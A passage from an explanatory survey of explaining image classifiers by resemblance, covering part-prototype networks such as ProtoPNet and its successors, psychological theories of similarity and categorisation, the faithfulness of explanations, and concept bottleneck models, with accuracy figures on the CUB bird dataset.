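# Explaining neural network decisions by prototypes, typical features and similar cases, and whether people can judge the explanations

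## Three ways to explain a decision by resemblance, and what a person must judge

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as the name of a bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through millions of additions and multiplications that nobody can read as reasons. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reasons. One family of its methods explains the label by resemblance: some part of the photograph looks like a known part, the photograph has the usual features of the class, or it is close to an earlier photograph with the same label. Much of the research uses CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a public collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species.

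An explanation by matching parts compares parts of an image with stored examples, called part-prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a network called ProtoPNet to make these comparisons. In *This Looks Like That*, they describe how it correctly labelled a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched a woodpecker head from the training photographs with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392.

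ProtoPNet does not produce the other two kinds of explanation, but both can be imagined for the same bird. An explanation by typical features would list red on the crown and nape, and black and white bars across the back. Features that people take as typical or defining of a class are called its canonical features. An explanation by the nearest case would show a single labelled photograph, the training image closest to the new one by the network's own measure. A person compares two small crops when judging matched parts, and checks words against a picture when judging a feature list. The nearest case leaves the most work to the viewer, who must compare two whole photographs without being told which aspects matter.

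### From a photograph to class scores

All three explanations depend on how a network represents a picture. ProtoPNet takes in a photograph as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in total. Layers of small filters then slide over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones while the grid shrinks. The output is a 7 by 7 grid with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position, depending on the version of the network.

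Such a list is called a latent vector, and the space of these vectors is the latent space. "Patch" can mean either a small region of the image or the latent vector at that position. Dividing the photograph evenly gives each of the 49 vectors a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. Training adjusts the filters so that the vectors help separate the classes, and this determines the distances between vectors.

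A standard network then averages the 49 vectors into one and multiplies the result by a set of learned weights for each class, which gives each class a score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j, where s_k is the score of class k. ProtoPNet replaces the averaging with a comparison. For every stored prototype, it computes a similarity score that rises as the latent distance between prototype and patch falls. The class score is a weighted sum of these scores.

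Chen and colleagues point out that the similarity scores are steps in the calculation that produced the label, so an explanation made from them is built in. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Each of the three kinds of resemblance can be either built in or post-hoc. For example, a nearest case is built in when the model assigns labels by looking up neighbours, and post-hoc when an engineer searches the training set after an ordinary network has decided.

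Explanations can also be judged by their plausibility and faithfulness. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026), following Jacovi and Goldberg, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness as how well it reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose a post-hoc method highlights the woodpecker's red crown. An ornithologist will probably find this convincing, which makes the explanation plausible. To test whether it is faithful, one could recolour the crown and compute the score again. If the score hardly changes, the network did not rely on the crown's colour.

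Built-in explanations have an advantage here because the model uses their scores, such as the 6.499, in its calculation. They can still mislead, though. The crop of a woodpecker's head beside that score is there for people to look at, and a person may think it shows something the score didn't measure.

### Elements and proportions

For any of these explanations, a person must judge whether the network based its decision on the right elements (parts, features or cases) and whether those elements contributed in the right proportions.

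A correct label doesn't show which features a network used or whether it weighted them sensibly. Three networks could all label the same photograph "red-bellied woodpecker" for different reasons. The first relies on the head and the wing in sensible proportion. The second relies on the tree bark behind the bird, because most woodpeckers in the training photographs cling to trunks. The third uses the head and the wing, but the wing decides almost everything. Nobody can tell the networks apart by their answers on this photograph, but the second may fail if the same bird is photographed at a garden feeder, and the third may fail if the wing is folded out of sight.

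Similarity scores also do not show how much each part contributes to the decision, because the model multiplies each score by a weight. If the head and wing both have a weight of 1, the head supplies about 60 per cent of their joint contribution (6.499 out of 10.891). If the head has a weight of 0.5 and the wing 1.5, the head's share drops to about a third, with the same similarity scores. These weights are invented, but a viewer who sees only the crops and their similarity scores cannot rule them out.

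The effect of a match also depends on how well the same part matches prototypes of rival classes. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a clay-colored sparrow prototype and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow prototype. With equal weights, the head favors the clay-colored sparrow by the difference, about 2.5. A head that matched both prototypes equally well would add the same amount to both totals and would not help distinguish the two species.

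"Right" can also mean two things. An explanation is right about the network, or faithful, if it reports the grounds the network used, and the network is right about the bird if an ornithologist would accept those grounds. A person can judge the grounds only if the explanation is faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is therefore worse than a faithful one that looks odd, because it hides the fault the person is looking for.

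### Cases, prototypes and exemplars

Explaining by resemblance is much older than image networks. Case-based reasoning, which grew out of work by Roger Schank and students at Yale in the early 1980s, solves a new problem by starting from a similar old one. Chen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who compare a suspected tumour with prototypical tumour images. The standard account has four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest photograph only retrieves and reuses. It has no revision step, in which a practitioner would notice that the old case does not quite apply.

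Psychologists have disagreed about what people compare a new thing with. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. This undermined the classical view that a category has defining features and that everything with those features belongs to it equally. Rosch and Mervis (1975) describe prototypes as the clearest cases and best examples of a category. In Rosch's *Principles of Categorization*, a prototype contains the attributes most representative of items inside the category and least representative of items outside it.

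The second half of that definition matters for canonical features. Rosch uses cue validity, the probability of a category given a cue. Red on the head is typical of the red-bellied woodpecker, but several other woodpeckers have it too, so it is better evidence for "woodpecker" than for this one species. A list of typical features can therefore be accurate but still give a poor idea of what distinguished the chosen label from the alternatives.

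Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item by recalling the stored examples, or exemplars, that it resembles, without needing a summary of the category. In their theory, the evidence for a category is the sum of the item's similarities to the stored members of that category, divided by the sum of its similarities to all stored items. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, this theory fitted people's classifications better than theories that add up evidence feature by feature. Later researchers objected that such experiments favour exemplar theories, because they use very few examples per category and categories that are hard to tell apart.

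Their rule for similarity gives each dimension a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values together, so one value near zero pulls the whole product towards zero. This fits the way people judge a shop mannequin, which nobody takes for a human being although it resembles one in most respects. The rule also favours one close match and one poor match over two middling ones. If every mismatch has the value s, an item that differs from one stored example in one dimension and from another in three scores s + s³, while an item that differs from both in two dimensions scores 2s². With s at 0.5, the scores are 0.625 and 0.5. ProtoPNet adds its weighted scores instead, so a strong match on the head can make up for a missing match on the wing. A person might therefore agree with the network on every element but combine them differently.

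### Similar in what respect?

Prototype and exemplar theories both take similarity for granted, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought nobody should do. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) argues that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity, because if any class of things counts as a property, every two things share the same number of properties. In a universe of n things, any two belong together to exactly 2^(n−2) classes. One therefore has to pick out the important properties, and which ones are important depends on the purpose. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and ownership, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. On this view, "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled", and once somebody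 fills the blank, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilograms only means that both weigh 20 kilograms.

The psychologist Amos Tversky turned the same dependence into a formula. In the contrast model of Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

where A and B are the features of the two things, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β weight the shared features, those only a has, and those only b has. The weights change with the task. Asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67 per cent of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent of another group chose West and East Germany as well.

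Judgements of similarity also depend on the alternatives offered. Tversky asked which country was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent said Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60. This shift was unusually large; the average over twenty such sets was 9 percentage points. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, found the effect in two preregistered replications. They also examined a rival mechanism, in which part of the shift comes from people choosing the swapped country itself, as 26 per cent did with Norway and 15 per cent with Poland in Tversky's example.

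A fixed distance cannot produce some of these judgments. Tversky's subjects found North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, but the distance between two latent vectors is the same in both directions. *Similarity in Context* reports experiments in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. Distances from a single point cannot form such a cycle. So a network that compares by latent distance will sometimes rank resemblances differently from how people do, however well its engineers train it.

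*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) responds to Goodman's conclusion. It accepts that similarity is flexible but argues that the process of comparing things systematically fixes the respects in which they are compared. For example, people judge a raccoon and a snake much more alike when someone mentions pets, and psychologists can study such shifts. This reply suits neural networks rather well, because a trained network's filters and distance measure determine which differences count, although a person viewing an explanation can't see which ones do.

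"This looks like that" is therefore incomplete until someone states in what respect the two are alike. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) show a ProtoPNet prototype taken from a white pelican, which could stand for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the shape of the beak. They altered hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation one at a time and recorded how far the similarity score fell. For the pelican, the hue and shape of the beak mattered. Another prototype, from a spotted catbird, matched a patch of quite different colour because the score depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hardly on hue. A person would probably have called that match a mistake. For a third prototype, which showed webbed feet, the network had mostly matched the red, although a viewer would naturally assume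 that the webbing counted.

### The argument that prototypes come naturally to people

Advocates of prototypes rest much of their case on psychology. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, apply the argument to tabular data, such as the rows and columns of a bank's or a hospital's records. The usual explanation for such data is a list of features with an importance weight for each. Citing Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking, they argue that people recognise a familiar example faster than they can weigh dozens of features, and they call prototypes "the cognitive path of least resistance". They see most promise in prototypical parts, which are small groups of features with bounded values. For example, a floor area of at least 250 square metres, a location within two kilometres of the centre and a construction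 date of 2020 or later would together make up "luxury property". They expect a part that clashes with a person's own idea of the category to interrupt quick approval and prompt a closer look.

They do not want prototypes to replace other explanations, and they concede that the cognitive benefits are largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. Hardly any networks yet learn prototypical parts from tabular data without expert help, so for now most of the support for the proposal comes from work on images and from psychology.

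Psychology supports prototype explanations less strongly than it appears to. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite Rosch for the claim that people classify things by comparing them with a mental centroid. But Rosch explicitly declined to offer the principles of categorization as a model of how adults categorize, and distinguished typicality from claims about mental processing "for which there is little evidence". Evans and Green (2006) similarly accept that typicality effects are real but doubt that prototype theory describes how people store knowledge. If Medin and Schaffer are right, individual cases are the natural thing to show people, which would favour nearest-case explanations over prototypes.

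The expected alarm is also less dependable than the argument requires, because it goes off when an example looks wrong to the person. Nauta and colleagues' webbed feet look right, so a viewer would approve them for a reason the network did not use. The catbird match looks wrong, although the network had found a real likeness in texture. Quick recognition helps only when the person and the network judge likeness by the same features. User studies are needed to find out whether that happens often enough. Karolczak and Stefanowski name a suitable measure, which is whether people who see prototypes begin to think harder when the model is wrong.

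## Building a classifier that compares image parts with prototypes

ProtoPNet built on an earlier network that compared whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits that stored 15 prototypes and labelled a new digit by its distances to them in latent space. A learned prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real image, so they also needed a way to turn it into a picture.

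They used an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image of 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers. A prototype also consists of 40 numbers, so the decoder can draw it. Training minimised four costs at once:

- the classification error
- the difference between each image and its rebuilt version
- the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image
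- the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype

The third loss term keeps the prototypes close to real images, and the fourth spreads them over the data. When Li and colleagues trained a version on computer-drawn cars without the third term, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images.

The network labelled 99.22 per cent of test digits correctly, against 99.23 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size. However, the decoded pictures of the prototypes could mislead. The model multiplies an image's distance from each prototype by a learned weight for each class, and a strongly negative weight lowers that class's score when the image is far from the prototype. One prototype looked like a 2, but its weight was −2.69 for the class "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Distance from this prototype therefore lowered the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score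 for 2. Li and colleagues point out that the shape looks like a 7 if one hides its tail and like an 8 if one joins two of its ends, which few people would notice from the picture alone.

Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Results on simpler pictures suggest that this is because the decoder can restore only what the short code preserves, and a code trained for classification drops whatever the labels do not require. Decoded prototypes of clothing lost their stripes and collars, and decoded cars all had the same average colour. A realistic picture of a bird needs details such as the branch, the light and the pose, which hardly help to identify the species.

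### From patches to a class score

Chen and colleagues removed the decoder and made each prototype identical to a patch of a training photograph, so that anyone can look at the photograph instead of a reconstruction. They also let prototypes stand for parts, so a bird's head and wing can match different training images.

The lower layers of ProtoPNet come from a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two added layers then produce the 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors, with every number between 0 and 1. Each of the 200 species has 10 prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total. For one photograph, the network computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every one of the 49 patches, or 98,000 distances. It turns each distance into a similarity score:

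s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε prevents division by zero when a patch and a prototype are identical. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21. The score drops to 0.69 at a squared distance of 1 and to less than 0.1 at a squared distance of 10, so only patches very close to the prototype get a high score.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which is called max pooling. This score measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the photograph, so a head at the bottom counts as much as one at the top. Before pooling, the 49 scores form a map, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to show where the match occurred. After pooling, the 2,000 scores enter the weighted sum for each species.

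Solving the formula for d² shows what the scores mean as distances:

d² = (1 − ε·eˢ) / (eˢ − 1)

For the head of the clay-colored sparrow, with ε at 0.0001, the scores of 3.954 (own species) and 1.447 (Brewer's sparrow) correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. Any ε up to 0.001 gives nearly the same distances. The Brewer's sparrow prototype was 16 times as far away in squared distance, although the own-species score was only 2.7 times as high. Each vector has 128 numbers between 0 and 1, so squared distances could in principle reach 128. Both prototypes are therefore close matches, and the network distinguishes the two sparrows by the small difference between them.

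The logarithm also compresses differences among good matches. In the woodpecker example, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392, which correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.0014 and 0.012. The head's squared distance from its prototype was about one ninth of the wing's, but its score was only one and a half times as high. A person who reads the scores as degrees of likeness will misjudge how much better one match is than another.

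### Training in three stages

The first stage trains the image layers and the prototypes together, in many small adjustments. During this stage the final weights stay fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so a match with the wrong prototype lowers the correct score. The quantity to minimise is

classification error + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two added costs. To compute the cluster cost, Clst, one takes each training image, finds the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own species, and averages these distances over all images. The separation cost, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of other species, with a minus sign. Minimising the sum therefore pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its patches away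 from the prototypes of other species.

Suppose the two sparrow prototypes above were the nearest of their kinds to that photograph. The photograph would then contribute 0.019 to the average in the cluster cost and −0.31 to the average in the separation cost. Training would tend to reduce the first distance, 0.019, and increase the second, 0.31.

The training photographs are labelled by species, but parts such as heads and wings are not marked, so a prototype can represent anything that helps to separate the species, including the background. Prototypes of the same species can also be alike, because the training loss requires an image to have only one nearby prototype of its own species and has no term that penalises this similarity.

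In the second stage, projection, the network replaces each prototype with the latent vector of the nearest patch from any training image of the same species. The photograph that the patch came from can then be displayed, cropped to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values on the enlarged similarity map. This crop may not show what produced the score.

Projection changes vectors that training has just tuned, so it could also change the labels. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for images that the network classified correctly beforehand. Their theorem assumes that the same patch of the image remains nearest to each prototype, and that no prototype moves far compared with its distance from that patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far is too far. At δ = 0.5, for example, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 22 per cent of its distance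 from the patch, and a prototype of another species by slightly less than 18 per cent. Under these and some further conditions, and with 10 prototypes per class, the correct score falls by at most

Δ = 10·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other score rises by more than Δ. The label therefore cannot change if the correct species was ahead by at least 2Δ.

This guarantee makes precise the idea that small movements are harmless, but it covers only very confident decisions, not a close call between two sparrows. The required lead is always greater than 20·log 2, or about 13.9, because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2. After the softmax, the correct species then has more than a million times the probability of the runner-up. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 for the prototypes of other species, whereas the first round of training uses −0.5.

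The third stage adjusts only the final weights. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of every weight that connects a prototype to a species other than its own. The penalty moves most of these weights from −0.5 to nearly 0. Chen and colleagues want this because they consider it a poor explanation to assign a bird to one species because it lacks a part of another. Because the rest of the network is fixed, the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Engineers can repeat the three stages several times.

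An automatic procedure can afterwards delete prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, since these prototypes usually show background. The patches nearest to a useful prototype mostly come from one species and show the same part, such as the yellow stripe on the wing of a golden-winged warbler.

### Accuracy, and the case for building the explanation in

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six standard networks on bird photographs cropped to the bird. Compared with the same network without prototypes, its largest drop in accuracy was from 81.5 to 78.0 per cent, with ResNet-152. Accuracy rose with two older networks, including from 75.1 to 78.0 per cent with VGG-19. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent. The combined score is still a list of matches and points, but the list is three times as long. Accuracy was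 lower on uncropped photographs, where three ProtoPNets reached between 72.7 and 75.7 per cent individually and 80.8 per cent together.

Rebuilding a classifier to make it explainable can lower its accuracy by a few points, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the accuracy unchanged. Cynthia Rudin, who also co-authored ProtoPNet and the digit network before it, gives the best-known argument for rebuilding anyway in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it would be equivalent to the original, and nobody would need the original. If it matches the original only 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which.

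Even if an imitation gives the same answers as the original model, it may use different features. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation such as "because this person is black" could reproduce most of the predictions and still misdescribe how the software works. For images, she criticises heat maps because they show which pixels a network attended to but not how it used them. In one of her illustrations, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog. She argues that a prototype network also shows how it uses the pixels, because it compares that part of the image with a particular example, and that its explanations "are the actual computations of the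 model".

Her argument against post-hoc methods goes too far in one respect, because an explanation can leave things out and still be true. For example, "Recolouring the crown lowers the score by 2" may be true of a network that nobody could imitate in full. Her positive claim about prototype networks is stronger, but it applies only to the last steps, from the distances to the class score. The layers that turn a photograph into 49 vectors are as unreadable as in any other network, and a real score can still come with a misleading picture, as happened with the webbed feet.

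Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that when many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is probably readable, so there is reason to keep looking for it. She concedes that readable models take more effort to build and that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary networks.

### Trees, shared prototypes and groups of patches

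With 2,000 prototypes, ProtoPNet's complete explanation is too long for anyone to read. Several successors are designed to shorten it, and others to make each match easier to interpret.

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype, and the network measures the distance d between that prototype and the nearest patch in the photograph. The right branch gets a weight of exp(−d) and the left branch gets the remainder, so the right branch gets about 90 per cent at a distance of 0.1 and about 14 per cent at a distance of 2. Multiplying the weights along the path to an end point, or leaf, gives the weight of that leaf. Each leaf has learned probabilities for the species, and the prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities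 over all leaves.

A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves assign nearly all the probability to one species or spread it almost evenly over all 200. Removing the leaves with evenly spread probability leaves about 202 prototypes and hardly changes the accuracy of 82.2 per cent. The trained model can also follow only the most probable path and still give the same label for 99.9 per cent of test images, which takes eight comparisons on average and at most nine. Projection left accuracy at 82.2 per cent because the prototypes were already very close to real patches. This result is better evidence than the theorem that projection does not harm the model's accuracy.

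Turning left in the tree means that a part is absent, so the tree reintroduces the reasoning from absence that Chen and colleagues tried to suppress. In one example, it identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Birdwatchers reason this way too, and it lets the tree use fewer prototypes. But a prototype near the top has to divide many species at once, and Nauta and colleagues found such prototypes less clear than those near the bottom. Inspecting the tree also revealed that it sometimes relied on the background. For example, it separated the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, since the terns in the training photographs usually appear against water or sky.

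ProtoPool (Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2022) keeps the weighted sum but lets several species share a prototype. During training, the model learns which prototypes belong to which species, first as soft proportions and finally as a fixed assignment. Sharing makes sense for birds, since many species have a spotted belly or a long beak, and it reduces the number of prototypes to about 202. However, the displayed example may then come from a different species from the bird in the image. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows a case in which ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. The two heads may share some property, but a single crop doesn't show which one.

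ProtoConcepts addresses this ambiguity by replacing the single stored vector with a ball in latent space. Every patch inside the ball receives the same score, so all the training patches inside it are equally valid pictures of the prototype, and a viewer can look for what they have in common. Training has no projection stage. It penalises large radii, because a ball that is too big collects unrelated patches, and it pulls several prototypes of the correct species towards each image so that the balls do not stay empty.

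The additional pictures can correct a false impression. For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, an ordinary ProtoPNet displayed a patch with a red throat, which is how birdwatchers recognise the male. The corresponding group of patches in ProtoConcepts suggested that the prototype covered more than the throat, including the grey head and the transition to the pale breast. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9 per cent against 78.0 for ProtoPNet with the same VGG-19 base. The radius must be chosen carefully, however. When Ma and colleagues added balls to ProtoPool and started them slightly too small, only 61 prototypes captured any patch, and accuracy fell from about 85 to 81.5 per cent after they deleted the empty ones.

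TesNet, a 2021 design by Jiaqi Wang and colleagues, compares vectors by the angle between them and trains the prototypes of each species to be nearly at right angles to one another. Two prototypes that point in the same direction respond to the same patches, so one of them is redundant. The right angles are meant to make each prototype stand for a separate concept. With DenseNet-161 as the base network, Ma and colleagues measured an accuracy of 81.5 per cent for TesNet and 80.1 per cent for ProtoPNet.

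PIP-Net (2023) is designed to give short explanations made of recognisable parts. It first learns parts through a self-supervised objective, which needs no labels, and then classifies with a sparse scoring sheet on which most weights are zero. Self-supervision helps because training on species labels alone does not require a network to treat two pictures of a beak as the same thing. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) list PIP-Net's accuracy on CUB as 84.3 per cent, compared with 84.2 per cent for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an ordinary network of the same type. They object to its two-stage training and its two additional loss terms, which an engineer has to balance against the classification error.

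### Keeping the prototypes apart

The ten prototypes of a species often cover the same region. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes lay on nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five lay on the background. Such repetition makes it look as if there is more evidence than there is, because six matched crops of the same wing pattern are closer to one reason than to six.

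In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace repeated prototypes to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the features of all images in a class shrink towards their average, since variation within a class does not improve the classification score. Prototypes that follow these features end up in the same place. Earlier designs added a penalty for prototypes that were too alike, but Jia and colleagues argue that the classification error can outweigh it. Their design, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes repetition impossible by keeping the prototypes of each class at exact right angles to one another after every training step. In mathematical terms, the prototypes stay on the Stiefel manifold.

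The explanation is only partly convincing. The original finding concerned one feature vector for a whole image, and Jia and colleagues extend it to individual patches. If all the patches of a species had become identical, there would be no differences left for prototypes at right angles to capture. But in their experiments, removing the constraint reduced accuracy on CUB from 88.4 to 85.2 per cent, and a measure of how consistently each prototype marks the same body part from 76.8 to 65.0.

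Two vectors at right angles can still respond to the same spot, because one patch can contain some of each. AMP therefore penalizes both spread-out and overlapping responses. It also learns a non-negative importance for each prototype and sets small values to exactly zero. Training started with ten prototypes per species, and most bird images ended up using three.

OPAL, the design by Carretero and colleagues, assigns five output channels to each species before training (1,000 in total for CUB) rather than learning prototypes. It then trains the image layers to produce useful values in these channels. At each position in the image, the channel values share a fixed total of 1, so a region that strongly supports one prototype cannot strongly support another. The network takes the highest value of each channel, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target for each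 species. Training takes one stage and uses only the ordinary classification error.

The target has equal values in the five channels of the species, so the design rewards the network for using five parts about equally. The cosine similarity between the vector and the target is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly over the five channels, but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it all falls into one. This discourages repetition, but it also means that the balance a person sees among the five contributions is partly a result of the designers' choice. An ornithologist may well think that one mark, such as a red throat, should be enough to identify the species.

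Lin and Wright's Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL) uses attention, an operation that lets every position in the image draw on information from the others. It runs ten attention units side by side and ties each one to a single prototype per species. The units tend to specialise in different patterns, so the prototypes should too. DAPL also adds a training penalty for responses outside the bird's outline. On Lin and Wright's diversity scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines overlap with uneven coverage of body parts, ProtoPNet scored 0.152, the ten-unit design 0.277, and the full version with the outline penalty 0.427. More than half of the improvement in diversity therefore came from the outline penalty, although Lin and Wright present the attention units as their main idea. The units accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, raising it from 76.13 to 81.57 per cent, while the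 outline penalty added only 0.12 points.

The published accuracies on CUB are hard to compare across papers:

| Base network | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Later designs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | TesNet 81.5, ProtoPool 80.3 | Ma and colleagues |
| DenseNet-161 | not given | 76.1 | DAPL 81.7 | Lin and Wright |
| DenseNet-161, larger images | 84.5 | 83.3 | TesNet 85.3, AMP 87.8 | Jia and colleagues |
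| ResNet-50, larger images | 85.1 | 84.0 | TesNet 86.2, AMP 88.4 | Jia and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | not given | PIP-Net 84.3, OPAL 85.6 | Carretero and colleagues |

With the same base network, ProtoPNet scores from 76.1 to 83.3 per cent, depending on image size and other details of the set-up. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence about the designs. Comparisons within one row are more reliable, and in the newest rows the prototype design is more accurate than the ordinary network. This supports Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, but it does not show that prototypes beat every other method, since Jia and colleagues also list an unreadable specialist model at 89.2 per cent with ResNet-50, just above AMP.

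The newest designs fit the other half of her argument less well. ProtoPNet displays the training patches whose vectors it uses in the calculation. AMP scores a photograph against abstract directions, then searches the training set for a patch that scores highly on each one. OPAL likewise illustrates its fixed channels with regions from other images of the predicted species. In both newer designs, the scores still contribute to the decision, but the displayed examples are post-hoc because the network never compared the photograph with them.

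### Prototypes from pretrained models

Much of the gain in accuracy since 2018 came from better base networks. ProtoPool scored 80.3 per cent with ResNet-34, and 85.5 per cent with the larger ResNet-50 after training on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. In the table above, only DAPL's change in prototype design raises accuracy by as much within a single row, and the ProtoPNet it was compared with was unusually weak. Looking for prototypes inside a large model that already represents images well is therefore an attractive approach.

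Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, attribute one approach to Zhu and colleagues. It starts from a pretrained vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention. The method groups similar patch vectors within each class into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype. Nobody needs to train the prototypes from scratch, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained model. A cluster centre is also an average that matches no real patch, so the display has the same weakness as in AMP and OPAL.

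Other methods explain a finished classifier without changing its predictions, which suits an organisation that has already tested and approved its model. Carretero and colleagues describe one that splits the weights of the final layer into part-prototypes, and another, EPIC, that applies a reversible transformation to the final channels so that each represents something clearer. They object that such methods can only explain the features the model already has, whereas a model trained with prototypes can learn features that are easier to show. Their own design does not yet work with vision transformers, because its competition between channels relies on convolutional networks keeping information local.

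ProtoSSL learns its prototypes in advance from unlabelled data. Song and colleagues worked mainly with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained a stock of prototypes so that two recordings of the same patient would activate similar ones. For a new diagnostic task, an algorithm assigns prototypes from this stock to the diagnoses. Projection then replaces each one with a segment of a real labelled recording, which restores the link between the displayed example and the calculation. With as few as 256 labelled recordings, the method outperformed prototype networks trained with labels from the start. It also worked on sound recordings. Needing fewer labels matters more in medicine than in classifying birds, because few hospitals have thousands of labelled examples of a rare condition.

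Medicine is also where the number of prototype models has grown fastest. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, more than four-fifths of them published since 2024. Most use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as summarizing a class when labelled images are scarce or helping to outline an organ in a scan. Of the 101 studies that the paper examined in detail, chosen largely for new methods, 26 offer explanations by parts or cases, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful.

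## Describing a decision by the typical features of a class

A part-prototype is a crop of a photograph, and it doesn't indicate which property of the crop mattered. Words can be more exact, since "red crown" leaves less open than a picture of a head. But the words help only if the number labelled "red crown" inside the network measures the redness of the crown, which researchers have found hard to achieve.

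### Attributes first, species second

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the decision into two steps. A network first computes a score for each named attribute, which they call a concept. A second function then computes the label from these scores alone. For CUB they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as a particular wing colour or beak shape, and the second function was a weighted sum of the scores for each species. A person can overwrite an attribute score and see whether the label changes.

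They trained the model in three ways. In independent training, the second function learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished first network produces, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once and minimises

label error + λ · (sum of attribute errors)

so the species labels also shape the attribute scores. Species accuracy on CUB was 76.0 per cent with independent training, 75.7 with sequential and 80.1 with joint, against 82.5 for an ordinary network. All three versions predicted about 97 per cent of the attributes correctly.

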